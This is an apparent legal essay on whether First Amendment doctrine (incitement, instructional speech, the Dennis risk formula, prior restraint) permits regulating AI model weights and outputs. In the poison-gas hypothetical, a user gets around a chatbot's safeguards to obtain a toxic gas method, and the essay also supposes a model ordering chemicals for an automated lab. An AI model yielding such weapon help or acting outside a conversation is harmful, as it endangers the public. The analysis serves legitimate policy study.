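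Both camps question how far the code cases apply to AI models. Paradis thinks the word "code" hides the difference between algorithms and data, and Atkinson and colleagues, who oppose protection for AI outputs, say that models are not code. Under the Third Circuit's factors, weights that people download mainly to run would have a poor claim to coverage, while weights released for researchers to study would have a better one.

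Rozenshtein allows exceptions too. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models, although most people use models over the internet and never need the weights. Someone might also publish weights as a protest against regulation, in which case intermediate scrutiny would apply. A safety rule on weights would most likely face intermediate scrutiny or no First Amendment review, and neither would require the government to show imminent harm. A rule that required developers to get permission before publishing would also raise the question of prior restraint.

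### Model outputs

An AI model's answers in plain English look much more like speech than its numerical weights do. The dispute is about whose speech the answers are, and whether that matters.

Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that a model's answers are not the speech of anyone with First Amendment rights. Developers can't predict how a model will answer a new question, and users ask because they want something other than their own thoughts. Salib compares developers to parents, whose children's remarks are not the parents' expression. Corporate ownership doesn't make the answers protected speech either, because companies' speech rights derive from those of the people in them.

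On this view, AI outputs still receive some indirect protection, because people have an interest in hearing them and use AI to write. Atkinson and colleagues would give them less protection. They argue that the outputs aren't speech because a model has no intention to communicate, and that users have at most a weak right to receive what isn't speech.

Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom argues from the rights of listeners, citing precedents on door-to-door leaflets and communist magazines sent by mail (Barthold 2026, in *AI + 1A*). In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court refused to let Los Angeles punish a bookseller for obscene books whose contents he might not know, because he would then stock fewer books and his customers would have less to read. Barthold expects vague duties about what AI models say to make AI companies restrict their models in a similar way. Eugene Volokh, Mark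 Lemley and Peter Henderson take a similar view in a 2023 essay. According to Salib, the essay treats AI outputs as often being their creators' speech and compares AI, as a tool for speaking, to the internet, which is fully protected.

Barthold also argues that companies edit their models by choosing the training data, setting the goals of later training and deciding what the model will refuse. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024, the public blamed Google for the message, and Google changed it. He compares a developer to the organizers of a Boston parade, whom the Supreme Court protected in 1995 although they let almost anyone march. The comparison has a weakness, because each marcher was a person with something to say.

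In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a suit on First Amendment grounds, saying the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The plaintiff's teenage son had killed himself after long exchanges with the company's chatbot, which played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The judge drew on a question Justice Barrett had raised in *Moody*, whether a person makes an expressive choice when a language model decides what to remove from a website. The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed the point. Barthold objects that nobody could say how much human choice is enough, and gives the example of Jackson Pollock, who didn't know where each drop of paint would land.

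Much of this disagreement is over *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the Attorney General refused him a visa. Mandel had no First Amendment right to enter, but the Supreme Court recognised that his American audience had an interest in hearing him. It still upheld the refusal because the government had given a legitimate reason. Salib infers that Congress could forbid a wide range of dangerous AI outputs for any legitimate reason. Barthold thinks the case favours neither side. The case does show that a restriction can be upheld even when listeners have rights. But Salib probably reads too much into it, because the Court's deference rested largely on Congress's unusual power over immigration, which a law on domestic software would not involve.

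Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, takes a middle position. He thinks AI has no more rights than a toaster, but that a law forbidding chatbots to criticise the president would violate their users' rights. Salib and his co-authors also think such a law would be unconstitutional, so there is little dispute about censorship of political opinions. Sunstein adds that speech a person has no right to make is also unprotected when an AI produces it. But he warns that a law telling developers to block "speech that is unprotected by the First Amendment" might be too vague to enforce, because the doctrine is complicated.

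His approach gives more weight to the category of the words than to their source. It is also the easiest of these positions for a court to adopt, since the judge need not decide what a language model is. A lawyer defending a safety rule would still have to say which category a dangerous but truthful answer belongs to. If it belongs to none, a ban on such answers would be content-based and might face strict scrutiny. Salib thinks a ban on instructions for VX, a nerve agent, might survive strict scrutiny, but he doubts that a broader ban would. People can often trick a model into producing something close to a forbidden answer, so he wants a buffer zone that also covers outputs such as help with making tear gas or rat poison, but strict scrutiny leaves little room for one.

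### Advocacy and instruction

The incitement test deals with people who urge others to break the law, and a model can explain how to make a weapon without urging anyone to do anything. It is therefore doubtful that the test usually governs speech that is dangerous to life, though Caplan and Salib, who disagree about almost everything else here, both assume it does.

The difference affects the reason for requiring imminence. People can answer a call for revolution with arguments against it, but they can't answer a correct recipe for a poison that way, because the person who wants it already has the motive and lacks only the method. More time lets that person gather materials, though it also gives the police a chance to find out.

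In 2002 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Stewart v. McCoy*, a case about an Arizona man convicted after advising a street gang on how to organise itself. The Ninth Circuit had thrown out his conviction under the incitement test because he had not called for anything imminent. Justice Stevens agreed with the decision not to hear the case but wrote separately that the reason for requiring imminence may not extend to "speech that performs a teaching function". He added that the Court had not yet considered how far the First Amendment protects instruction.

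The leading case on instructional speech is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin Press sold *Hit Man*, a manual on how to commit murder for money and escape arrest. About a year after ordering a copy, James Perry was hired to commit murder and killed three people in Maryland, following many of the book's instructions closely. When the victims' relatives sued, Paladin agreed, for the purposes of its motion to end the case, that it had intended the book to help criminals and that the book had helped Perry. Paladin argued that the First Amendment still protected it because it had not incited imminent crime.

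A district court accepted that argument, but the Fourth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment does not bar a claim for aiding and abetting a murder just because the help took the form of words. It cited earlier decisions against people who had taught others how to make drugs or evade taxes. The court held that detailed instruction was not the abstract advocacy that the incitement test protects, so the year between the sale and the killings didn't matter. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, and Paladin later settled and withdrew the book. Paradis argues for strict scrutiny of restrictions on model weights, but accepts that courts give regulators more room over such instructions and says that a ban on AI systems generating them would have support in precedent.

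*Rice* does not settle the matter nationally. Ten years earlier, the Fifth Circuit had applied the incitement test in *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine*, after a fourteen-year-old died copying a dangerous sexual practice described in the magazine. The family lost, even though the article explained how people did it. The outcomes may differ because Hustler's article warned readers against trying the practice, whereas Paladin admitted that it meant to help criminals.

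*Rice* is an example of what courts call speech integral to criminal conduct. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), the Supreme Court let Missouri stop a union from picketing an ice company to make it join an illegal restraint of trade. The Court reasoned that illegal conduct does not become legal because people carry it out partly through language. For the same reason, the state can punish someone who aids a crime with advice, even if the crime is far off. This category covers speech only when it is part of a crime, and that limit matters for AI. If a thousand curious people read the same instructions and none of them plans a crime, the instructions have not aided one.

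In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a federal law against knowingly giving "material support", including training and expert advice, to groups the government lists as foreign terrorist organizations. An American human rights group wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party to use international law and petition the United Nations. The lessons were about peaceful methods, and nobody claimed that they would lead to an attack soon. The Court applied a more demanding standard than intermediate scrutiny because the law restricted the plaintiffs according to what they said, but it did not apply the incitement test.

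Chief Justice Roberts described the law as a preventive measure against "aid that makes the attacks more likely to occur". The Court deferred to the judgment of Congress and the State Department that support for a group's peaceful activities could free its other resources for violence. Roberts wrote of the government preventing "imminent harms", but the Court did not require the government to prove that any harm was imminent. He wrote that officials need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle".

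Defenders of AI safety laws rely on *Holder* and on the cases about speech integral to crime. The joint Lawfare article argues that, even if weights or outputs are partly expressive, the capabilities that SB 1047 targeted would almost certainly fall into one of those categories. The article is too confident about *Holder*. The Court stressed that the law covered only support coordinated with listed groups or given at their direction, did not restrict independent advocacy, and involved foreign affairs. It declined to say that a similar law on domestic groups would be valid. A company that answers questions from the general public is not coordinating with a terrorist group. *Holder* does show that the Court will sometimes accept a prediction of harm in place of imminence when the danger is grave and the restriction is narrow.

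### Whose intent, and how likely a harm

The incitement test fits AI reasonably well in at least one situation. If a chatbot told an angry user to burn down a neighbour's house tonight, it would be urging a specific crime that could be both likely and imminent. But the test also requires that someone direct the words at producing the crime, and it is hard to say who that would be.

*The user* is the easiest person to judge. If a user has a model write a call to riot and then reads it to a crowd, the model is a writing tool and the relevant intent is the user's. The user who receives the advice about arson is the audience, so he may be guilty of arson but not of incitement.

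The developer usually wants to prevent the harm that occurred. It may have trained the model to refuse such requests, which makes its position very different from Paladin's. It does know that some users will misuse the product, but such general knowledge is rarely enough to make it liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a unanimous Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by knowing that the group used their services and failing to remove it. Sunstein suggests asking whether the people behind an AI system were reckless or negligent, an approach that resembles product liability. Both standards are lower than the incitement test allows.

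The model produced the words, but Salib says it isn't clear what it would mean to ask whether an AI intended a harmful result. Even if judges accepted that models have intentions, they would still need a person or company to hold responsible.

In speech cases, the intent requirement separates an agitator from a historian whose book happens to inspire lawless action. If courts applied it to AI, the government would lose every case in which a model misbehaved against its developer's wishes, even if the harm were certain and an hour away. A legislature could write an imminence rule for AI that left out intent, but it could not claim that this new rule came from the Constitution.

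The likelihood requirement is also hard to apply to AI models. In *Hess*, the Court asked whether one remark would move one crowd to act. A model may answer similar questions from millions of people, almost all of whom will do no harm. Suppose each dangerous answer has a one in a million chance of leading to an attack. No single answer makes an attack likely, so none would count as incitement. But if the model gives two million such answers, the chance of at least one attack is about 86 percent, assuming the users act independently.

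A regulator would care about the second number. Free speech lawyers have good reason to resist it, because the same arithmetic would justify restricting a popular chemistry textbook, and this reasoning comes close to the old bad tendency test. A fairer comparison would count only the attacks that happen because of the model, not those by people who would have found the method in a library. That figure is harder to estimate, but developers and governments can at least test for it.

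### A weapon request under both questions

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to poison the people in a certain office. He gets around the model's safeguards, and it gives him a workable way to make a toxic gas. He does nothing for four months.

Whether the answer is speech depends on which scholar the judge finds convincing. Salib would say that it is nobody's protected speech and that the man's interest in reading it is weak. Barthold would treat it as information the man has a right to receive, subject to narrow exceptions. Sunstein's approach would have the judge ask whether a human chemist could lawfully have given the same answer. A chemist who had heard the man's plan would risk prosecution under a 1999 federal law, which makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it for a violent federal crime. The law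 does not require that crime to be imminent.

The next question is which test to apply, and that depends on what the government is trying to do. Its main options are below.

| Government action | Likely test | Would the government have to show imminence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prosecute the man for attempted murder once he starts buying materials | Ordinary criminal law | No |
| Prosecute the developer for incitement | Incitement test | Yes, and the case would fail on intent as well |
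| Hold the developer liable for aiding him | Intent or knowledge, as in *Rice* | No |
| Require developers to block such answers | Intermediate or strict scrutiny | No, though a remote danger would weaken the government's case |
| Forbid publication of the model's weights | Intermediate scrutiny or none, apart from the rules on prior restraint | No |

Only the prosecution for incitement would require proof of imminence, and no sensible prosecutor would bring it, because the developer did not encourage the man to do anything. Liability for aiding him would also be hard to establish, because nobody at the company knew about the plan when the model answered, and the company had tried to prevent such answers.

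The company's position would change if an automated filter flagged the conversation and an employee read it the following week. If the company then left the account open and the model kept helping, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew what the man intended. The man might still be months away from acting, but that would not be a defence.

The case for protection would weaken further if the model ordered the chemicals itself and sent instructions to an automated laboratory, rather than only answering. Its output would then lead to harm without a human reading it, and under *Corley*, messages that only make machines act are not speech. The government could treat the model's actions as conduct from the start, even if courts had fully accepted Barthold's argument about the written answer.

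## Weighing the gravity of a harm against its probability

Speech law once had a test that did not require imminence. It came from the prosecution of American Communist Party leaders, whom the government accused of teaching violent revolution with no set date.

### The *Dennis* convictions

In July 1948 the government indicted the Communist Party's leaders under the Smith Act for conspiring to organise the party as a group that advocated overthrowing the government by force, and to advocate this themselves. After a nine-month trial the jury convicted all eleven defendants, and all but one received five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The First Amendment Encyclopedia notes that the need to show a "present" danger was awkward for such prosecutions, because few if any Communist sympathisers were calling for imminent violence.

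Judge Learned Hand addressed this difficulty on appeal in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Dennis et al* (1950). He asked how long a government that has discovered such a conspiracy must wait before acting. He answered that courts must ask "whether the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability, justifies" as much restriction of speech as necessary to avoid the danger.

Hand had deliberately written "improbability" instead of "remoteness". If two evils are equally likely, he thought it "wholly irrational" to prevent the immediate one and tolerate the later one, unless we are indifferent to the people who come after us. He thought delay matters only because something may happen in the meantime to weaken the effect of the speech. He admitted that forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they extend, but he treated the question of how imminent a harm is as another way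 of asking how probable it is.

Hand found the danger in 1948 probable enough because the Soviet Union was blockading Berlin, Communist parties were strong in western Europe, and any border incident might have started a war. He relied on these facts about world politics and did not estimate how likely the American Communist Party was to attempt a revolution.

The Supreme Court affirmed the convictions by six votes to two in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). Chief Justice Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted Hand's sentence as the rule. Justices Frankfurter and Jackson wrote separately. Vinson said that the government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed", or for someone to add the catalyst when the ingredients of a reaction are present.

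Vinson also said that even a doomed revolt would do enough damage for Congress to prevent it, so "probability of success" could not be the criterion. This fits badly with the formula he adopted. If the evil is the attempt itself, any disciplined group that intends to try will meet the test, because an attempt is likely and the discount for improbability is small.

Justice Black dissented, pointing out that the government had not charged the defendants with any act meant to overthrow it, only with agreeing to meet and to publish certain ideas later. He called this "a virulent form of prior censorship" and hoped that a later Court would restore the First Amendment in calmer times.

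Justice Douglas, the other dissenter, said he would have had no doubts if the defendants had been teaching sabotage or how to plant bombs. But they had mainly taught from four books that anyone could lawfully keep on a library shelf. He found no evidence in the record of the party's numbers or its positions in the police, the armed forces and industry. He called American Communists "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas", and he wanted "plain and objective proof" of an imminent evil before the state could punish speech.

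Someone who accepts Hand's reasoning can reject Douglas's complaint about timing. His complaint about evidence is harder to dismiss, because a court can't discount an evil by its improbability if nobody has tried to find out how probable it is. Douglas's exception for teaching sabotage also matters for AI, since the main worry about AI and weapons is that a model will give instructions for making them.

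The Court did not use Hand's formula in *Brandenburg* (1969). Hammer (1988), in *Free Speech and the "Acid Bath"*, concludes that the formula no longer guides First Amendment decisions, based on Black's and Douglas's separate opinions in *Brandenburg*. That is right for advocacy, but the Court never overruled *Dennis*, and it quoted Hand's sentence again in 1976, when it struck down an order that barred the press from reporting details of a murder case before trial. Lawmakers could also adopt the formula for AI, and some statutes on other dangers already strike a similar balance.

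### The formula and its relatives

In symbols, Hand's rule is to restrict when

P × G > C

where P is the probability of the harm, G is its gravity and C is the cost of the restriction, including the value of the speech or technology lost.

Hand had used the same comparison three years earlier in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Under the standard doctrine, as Helmreich and Pritchard's *Against the Odds* describes it, courts decide whether someone was careless by weighing the probability and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. If a $500 repair would remove a one in 100 chance of a $200,000 loss, the expected loss is $2,000, so skipping the repair is negligent.

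The formula works better in negligence cases than in censorship. In a negligence case, someone has already been hurt, and a barge owner who took too little care must pay. An official who restricts speech acts before any harm occurs, and other people bear most of the burden. No harm follows if the restriction succeeds or if it was unnecessary, so the official may never learn whether it was needed.

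The short version also omits a condition in Hand's original sentence, that the restriction be no more than is *necessary* to avoid the danger. Hammer points out that without this condition, a blanket ban and a narrow one would both pass, provided the benefit outweighed the drawbacks of each.

Imminence does not appear in the formula at all. A one in 100 chance of a disaster next week counts the same as a one in 100 chance of the same disaster in ten years. Richard Posner, a federal judge and a leader of the economic analysis of law, later proposed a version that partly restores time. According to Hammer, Posner would allow a restriction when

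V + E < P × L / (1 + i)ⁿ

Here V is the value of the speech lost and E is the cost of the mistakes officials and courts will make in applying the rule. L is the size of the harm, n is the number of years until it occurs, and i is a yearly discount rate, like an interest rate. At a rate of 3 percent, a harm ten years away counts for about three-quarters of its full size, and a harm fifty years away for a little under a quarter. The weight shrinks gradually and never reaches zero. If the rate is zero, every harm counts as though it were imminent, which is close to Hand's position.

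### A three-month delay

A formula of this kind looks well suited to advanced AI. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing, contrasted the common, concrete harms of software that scores job applicants or tenants with the risks of the most advanced models, which it described as "speculative and remote" for the moment but possibly "catastrophic or even existential". "Remote" can mean either unlikely or far off, a distinction Hand drew. An imminence rule would exclude a distant harm, however likely, while Hand's formula would count it, weighted by its probability.

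In an invented example, a developer is about to release a model that officials fear will help someone start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. They put the chance at one in 1,000, so the expected number of deaths is 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100. This is an average over many such decisions, since nobody dies in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 100,000 people die in the remaining one.

Suppose officials could order a three-month delay that would remove the danger completely but cost $2 billion in lost sales and lost benefits to users. If the government values preventing one death at $10 million, the delay is worth ordering when it would prevent more than 200 expected deaths.

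| Chance of the epidemic | Expected deaths | Value of preventing them | Is a $2 billion delay worth it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | $10 million | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $100 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $1 billion | No |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | $10 billion | Yes |

The answer changes at a probability of one in 500. Two honest experts could easily disagree about whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in 100, and the outcome would then depend entirely on whose estimate was used.

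It is generous to assume that a delay removes the danger, so P should be the reduction in probability that the restriction brings about. If the developer spends the three months on better safeguards and they halve the chance of an epidemic, the delay is worth its cost only if the original chance was above one in 250. If the model is released unchanged, the delay has mostly postponed the danger. C may also include deaths. If the model would have saved 300 lives in those three months by speeding up medical research, the delay costs $5 billion, and the original chance would have to be above one in 200 even if the delay removed the danger entirely.

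### When the stakes are large enough to justify anything

The main objection to the formula is that it justifies almost any restriction if the harm is large enough. If the harm were the death of all eight billion people alive instead of the epidemic, the same $2 billion delay would be worth ordering whenever the chance of extinction was above one in 40 million. Nobody can tell a risk of one in 40 million from a risk a hundred times smaller, so an official could order the delay because of a possibility that no one can rule out. Three months later the chance would probably look much the same, and the official could order another delay.

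In *Dennis*, Vinson called protection from violent overthrow "the ultimate value of any society". With the harm rated that grave, the Court upheld long sentences without evidence of how strong the Communist Party was. Hammer quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin calling the decision "shameful". Dworkin believed that rights mean little if the government can override them whenever that would improve the general welfare, so a more accurate weighing of gravity against probability would not have satisfied him. Hammer makes a more practical criticism, that saying a restriction is justified when it does more good than harm is almost the same as saying that judges should decide correctly, and that the controversy starts when somebody has to supply the numbers.

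Very large stakes can appear on both sides. A developer could argue that the delayed model would have had a one in 40 million chance of helping to stop a pandemic that would otherwise end the human race, and nobody could rule that out either. When both sides rely on tiny chances of enormous outcomes, the formula settles the question only for people who already trust one side's guesses more.

A defender of the formula can start with Posner's E, the cost of error. Judges and officials are part of the system that radical speech attacks, so they are likely to exaggerate its danger. Hammer thinks that giving E significant weight would protect speech very broadly, and might explain why courts have been so deferential to speech. But E is finite, so while it can outweigh 100 expected deaths, it can hardly outweigh a serious estimate of billions.

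Requiring a minimum probability answers the objection more directly. Masur (2007), in *Probability Thresholds*, argues that the Supreme Court already does this when free speech conflicts with national security. A threat must reach a certain likelihood before the Court considers it, rather than simply being included in a comparison of harms and benefits. Masur defends this by arguing that the government usually has more information than the people it wants to silence, and that judges, like everyone else, overestimate very unlikely dangers that provoke strong emotions.

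The second reason applies fully to human extinction. The first is weaker for AI, because the developer often knows more about its model than the government does. A threshold of one in 10,000 would require officials to ignore a one in 20,000 chance of everyone alive dying, which amounts to 400,000 expected deaths. Some people would accept that to prevent governments from acting on fantasies, while others would think it absurd.

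A threshold does little good if officials can pick any number above it, so it also needs a minimum standard of evidence. For an AI model, officials might have to show in a test, which others could repeat, that the model or a close predecessor can do the dangerous thing, and explain how that ability would lead to the harm. In *Dennis*, the equivalent would have been evidence of the Communist Party's numbers and positions, which Justice Douglas looked for and did not find. Such a standard would also rule out endless delays based on bare possibility. It would be least useful for a model still in training, because there would be no finished model to test.

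Someone might still prefer the imminence test to any of these repairs. Sunstein (2016), in *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, considers three reasons why speech law does not simply weigh costs and benefits, as most American regulation does. He rejects the first, that nobody can put numbers on speech, because judges could weigh the two sides informally. He gives considerable weight to the second, that governments are biased when they assess speech, but thinks institutional safeguards might reduce the bias. He thinks the best reason is that the imminence rule has done little harm, because the speech it protected turned out not to be harmful. That was probably true in the United States from 1960 to 2001, he thinks, but terrorist recruitment raises fair questions about whether it still is.

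The third reason can't yet support an imminence rule for AI. No AI system has caused a disaster that killed 100,000 people, but the record is short. If the chance were 1 percent a year, five years without such a disaster would still be about 95 percent likely. The record for speech is longer, and the worst outcomes in it were mostly much smaller.

In *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner defended weighing the costs and benefits of preventing disasters. When nobody can estimate a disaster's probability, he suggested dividing what a government spends on preventing it by the loss it would cause, which gives the probability that the spending implies. The figure of one in 500 in the example above comes from the same division. Officials then only have to judge whether the real probability is higher or lower, which is easier than estimating it. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein argued that governments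 should sometimes guard against the worst case when they can't assign probabilities. But he insisted on counting the costs of precautions, partly because precautions can create dangers of their own.

### How much anyone knows about the odds

Biological weapons are the AI danger with the most careful published estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to match the team's score only after 2030, but a separate test showed that it already had.

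An increase of 1.2 percentage points in the yearly risk of 100,000 deaths adds 1,200 expected deaths a year, or 300 in three months. That is more than the 200 needed to justify the hypothetical delay. But the survey estimated the effect of language models in general, so delaying one model would remove only part of the risk if criminals could use another.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates expected harm using past cases, expert judgments and comparisons with similar events. In its scenario, AI lets an extra 10 percent of people with a science or engineering degree make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, which would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage.

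The 12,000 is ten times the figure derived from the survey, although the increase in probability is smaller, because the estimated gravity is higher. The calculation implies that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people, while the survey asked only about epidemics causing at least 100,000 deaths. An estimate of G can therefore be as uncertain as an estimate of P, and the formula multiplies the two errors.

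The spread is wider for extinction. In a 2022 tournament, 169 participants forecast various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the median forecasts for extinction from engineered pathogens as 0.01 percent among superforecasters (people with exceptional records on ordinary forecasting questions) and 1 percent among biorisk experts. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent and the AI experts' was 3 percent. AI has changed enormously since 2022, so these figures are out of date, but the hundredfold gap on pathogens is still a reason for caution about writing a single probability into law.

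Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of the chance of extinction by AI rest only on personal judgment, and that putting a number on such a judgment makes speculation look like measurement. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can work out an asteroid's path from physics, but neither method is available for extinction by AI. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is little evidence that their extinction estimate is reliable, because estimates of 1 percent and 0.01 percent will both look right for as long as nothing happens.

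Their argument is a strong objection to a law that would let officials restrict AI because of a survey average, but a weaker reason to avoid using probabilities altogether. A government that decides not to delay a model has in effect judged the risk too low to justify a delay, so it may as well state what level of risk would justify one. The argument is also weaker for biological attacks, because there are past cases to learn from and researchers can test what a model enables people to do.

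Low estimates deserve suspicion too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) point out in *Probing the improbable* that an expert's calculation of the chance of a disaster holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and the risk is one in 1,000 if it does. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. A developer's assurance that a catastrophe is practically impossible is therefore only as reliable as the reasoning behind it.

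Less is known about how much a restriction would reduce the danger. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts in early 2025 to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts were not very optimistic that any of these measures would lead developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors among the least promising, and preferred voluntary standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks. Their ratings partly reflect what they thought was politically feasible, so they are an imperfect guide to what would work.

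Participants in the biological survey estimated that stronger protections on AI models, combined with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring the yearly risk back down to about 0.4 percent, close to where it started. If they are right, Hand's condition that a restriction be necessary would count against a general delay, because less burdensome measures would remove most of the same risk.

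## Prior restraint: forbidding in advance

A government that delays an AI model's release acts before the public has used it. The Communist leaders in *Dennis* went to prison only after a jury had convicted them, and a prosecutor who relies on the incitement test must also wait until someone has spoken. When a government order or licence rule stops expression before it happens, courts treat it as a prior restraint and presume that it is invalid, even if the state could lawfully punish the speech afterwards.

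The presumption against prior restraint protects only expression, so an order against publishing model weights is an ordinary regulation if courts decide that publishing them is not speech. If courts decide it is, the government will need a justification that it has rarely managed to supply. A ban on training is further from the core of the doctrine, because it stops a company from running computers and affects expression only indirectly, by preventing the model from being created.

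Distrust of advance control comes from England, where printers once needed a licence from an official censor. Parliament let that system lapse in 1695. William Blackstone, whose legal commentaries shaped early American law, later defined the liberty of the press as freedom from such licences, and saw nothing wrong with punishing a printer after publication.

There are practical reasons for treating the two differently. A newspaper that fears prosecution can still publish, and the government must then persuade a jury, which can consider what happened afterwards. Under an injunction, the newspaper must hold the story while the case is argued, and the judge has only predictions to go on. A court can usually jail someone for defying its order even if the order was unconstitutional. Martin Luther King and other marchers served jail sentences in Birmingham on that basis in 1967. Censors also tend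 to err towards refusal, since they may be blamed for a harmful publication but hardly ever for one they blocked.

These reasons assume that punishment afterwards is a tolerable substitute for forbidding in advance. A newspaper company has assets and a reputation to lose, and most of the harm a newspaper can do is limited. A court could fine an AI developer after a disaster, but the fine wouldn't recover the copies of its model's weights.

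### *Near* and its exceptions

Jay Near edited the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis scandal sheet that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. The police chief stopped vendors from selling it because, he said, it was "inciting to riot", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota (1931)*. The paper attacked him for this in its issue of 15 October 1927. The county attorney then went to court to close the paper under a state law that let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and the trial judge did so.

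The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Chief Justice Hughes objected that a publisher who wanted to start again would first have to satisfy a judge that the new paper was fit to print, which he considered the essence of censorship. Officials the paper had libelled could still sue for damages.

Hughes allowed for exceptions. He wrote that nobody would question a wartime government's power to stop people from obstructing recruitment or from publishing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops", and he supported this with a sentence from *Schenck*. His other exceptions were obscenity and incitement to violence or to the forcible overthrow of the government.

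Printing a troopship's sailing date differs from most of the speech in the incitement cases because it persuades nobody. It gives an enemy who already wants to sink the ship the one fact he lacks, and an editorial the next day cannot undo that. Instructions for making a pathogen would work in much the same way, so the troopship is a better precedent for restricting dangerous AI outputs than anything in the law of incitement. But the example is very narrow. The ship exists, its route is known and the enemy is looking for it, so anyone can see how publication would lead to deaths within days.

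### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing extracts from a classified Defense Department history of American decisions about Vietnam. The government asked a court to stop it. Judge Murray Gurfein ordered a temporary halt but then refused a longer injunction. He found that publishing these historical documents would not "seriously breach the national security", according to the encyclopedia entry *New York Times Co. v. United States*. The government appealed, and on 23 June the Second Circuit sent the case back for Gurfein to consider new government filings about "grave and immediate danger". Meanwhile, the *Washington Post* had started its own series and been sued too.

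The Supreme Court took both cases and ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three on 30 June. In a brief unsigned opinion, it held that the government had a heavy burden of justification and had not met it. All nine justices also wrote separate opinions. Black and Douglas thought the First Amendment forbade any such injunction, so the standard that lawyers now cite comes from justices who accepted that one might be permissible.

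Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the national interest. He still voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". This requirement of certainty is much harder to satisfy than the incitement test's requirement that lawless action be likely. Stewart's standard also excludes damage that depends on a long series of further decisions by other people, and damage the government could later repair.

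Justice Brennan went further and would have required the government to prove, even for a temporary order, that publication must inevitably, directly and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. He kept to this position five years later in a case about press coverage of a murder trial, where he limited prior restraints to publications that would cause "virtually certain, direct, and immediate" national harm, according to Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*.

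White's separate opinion most clearly states the difference between stopping speech and punishing it. He said he would have no difficulty upholding criminal convictions on facts that did not justify an injunction. The newspapers had therefore won the right to publish, but they had no assurance against later prosecution.

In the 1976 murder case, Chief Justice Burger's majority opinion quoted Hand's formula from *Dennis* instead of using Stewart's words. Burger then asked whether measures short of silencing the press would have worked, and whether the order would actually prevent the danger. The press won, but a government lawyer defending a restraint on an AI model would still much prefer Burger's questions, since none of them requires certainty. The trial judge in 1976, however, was trying to protect a defendant's right to a fair trial, and in national security cases lawyers and judges have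 mostly looked to Stewart.

### The hydrogen bomb article

A federal judge has only once applied these standards to a weapon of mass destruction and stopped a magazine from publishing. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had researched an article on how hydrogen bombs work for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He and the editors wanted to show that government secrecy about nuclear weapons was futile and kept citizens from debating them properly. On 27 February 1979 the Department of Energy received a copy of the article from the magazine's managing editor, who asked officials to check its technical accuracy.

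Officials replied that much of it was secret under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act covers "all data" on the design or manufacture of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified them, so a private citizen's own deductions can be secret from the moment he writes them down. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The department offered to help rewrite the technical passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

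Judge Robert Warren temporarily stopped publication the next day and granted a longer injunction on 26 March, explaining his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Both sides had filed statements from eminent scientists, who disagreed. Hans Bethe, a physicist whose statement the government submitted, wrote that the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described. The defendants' experts said that any diligent person could find it. Warren considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided this would only add more opinions.

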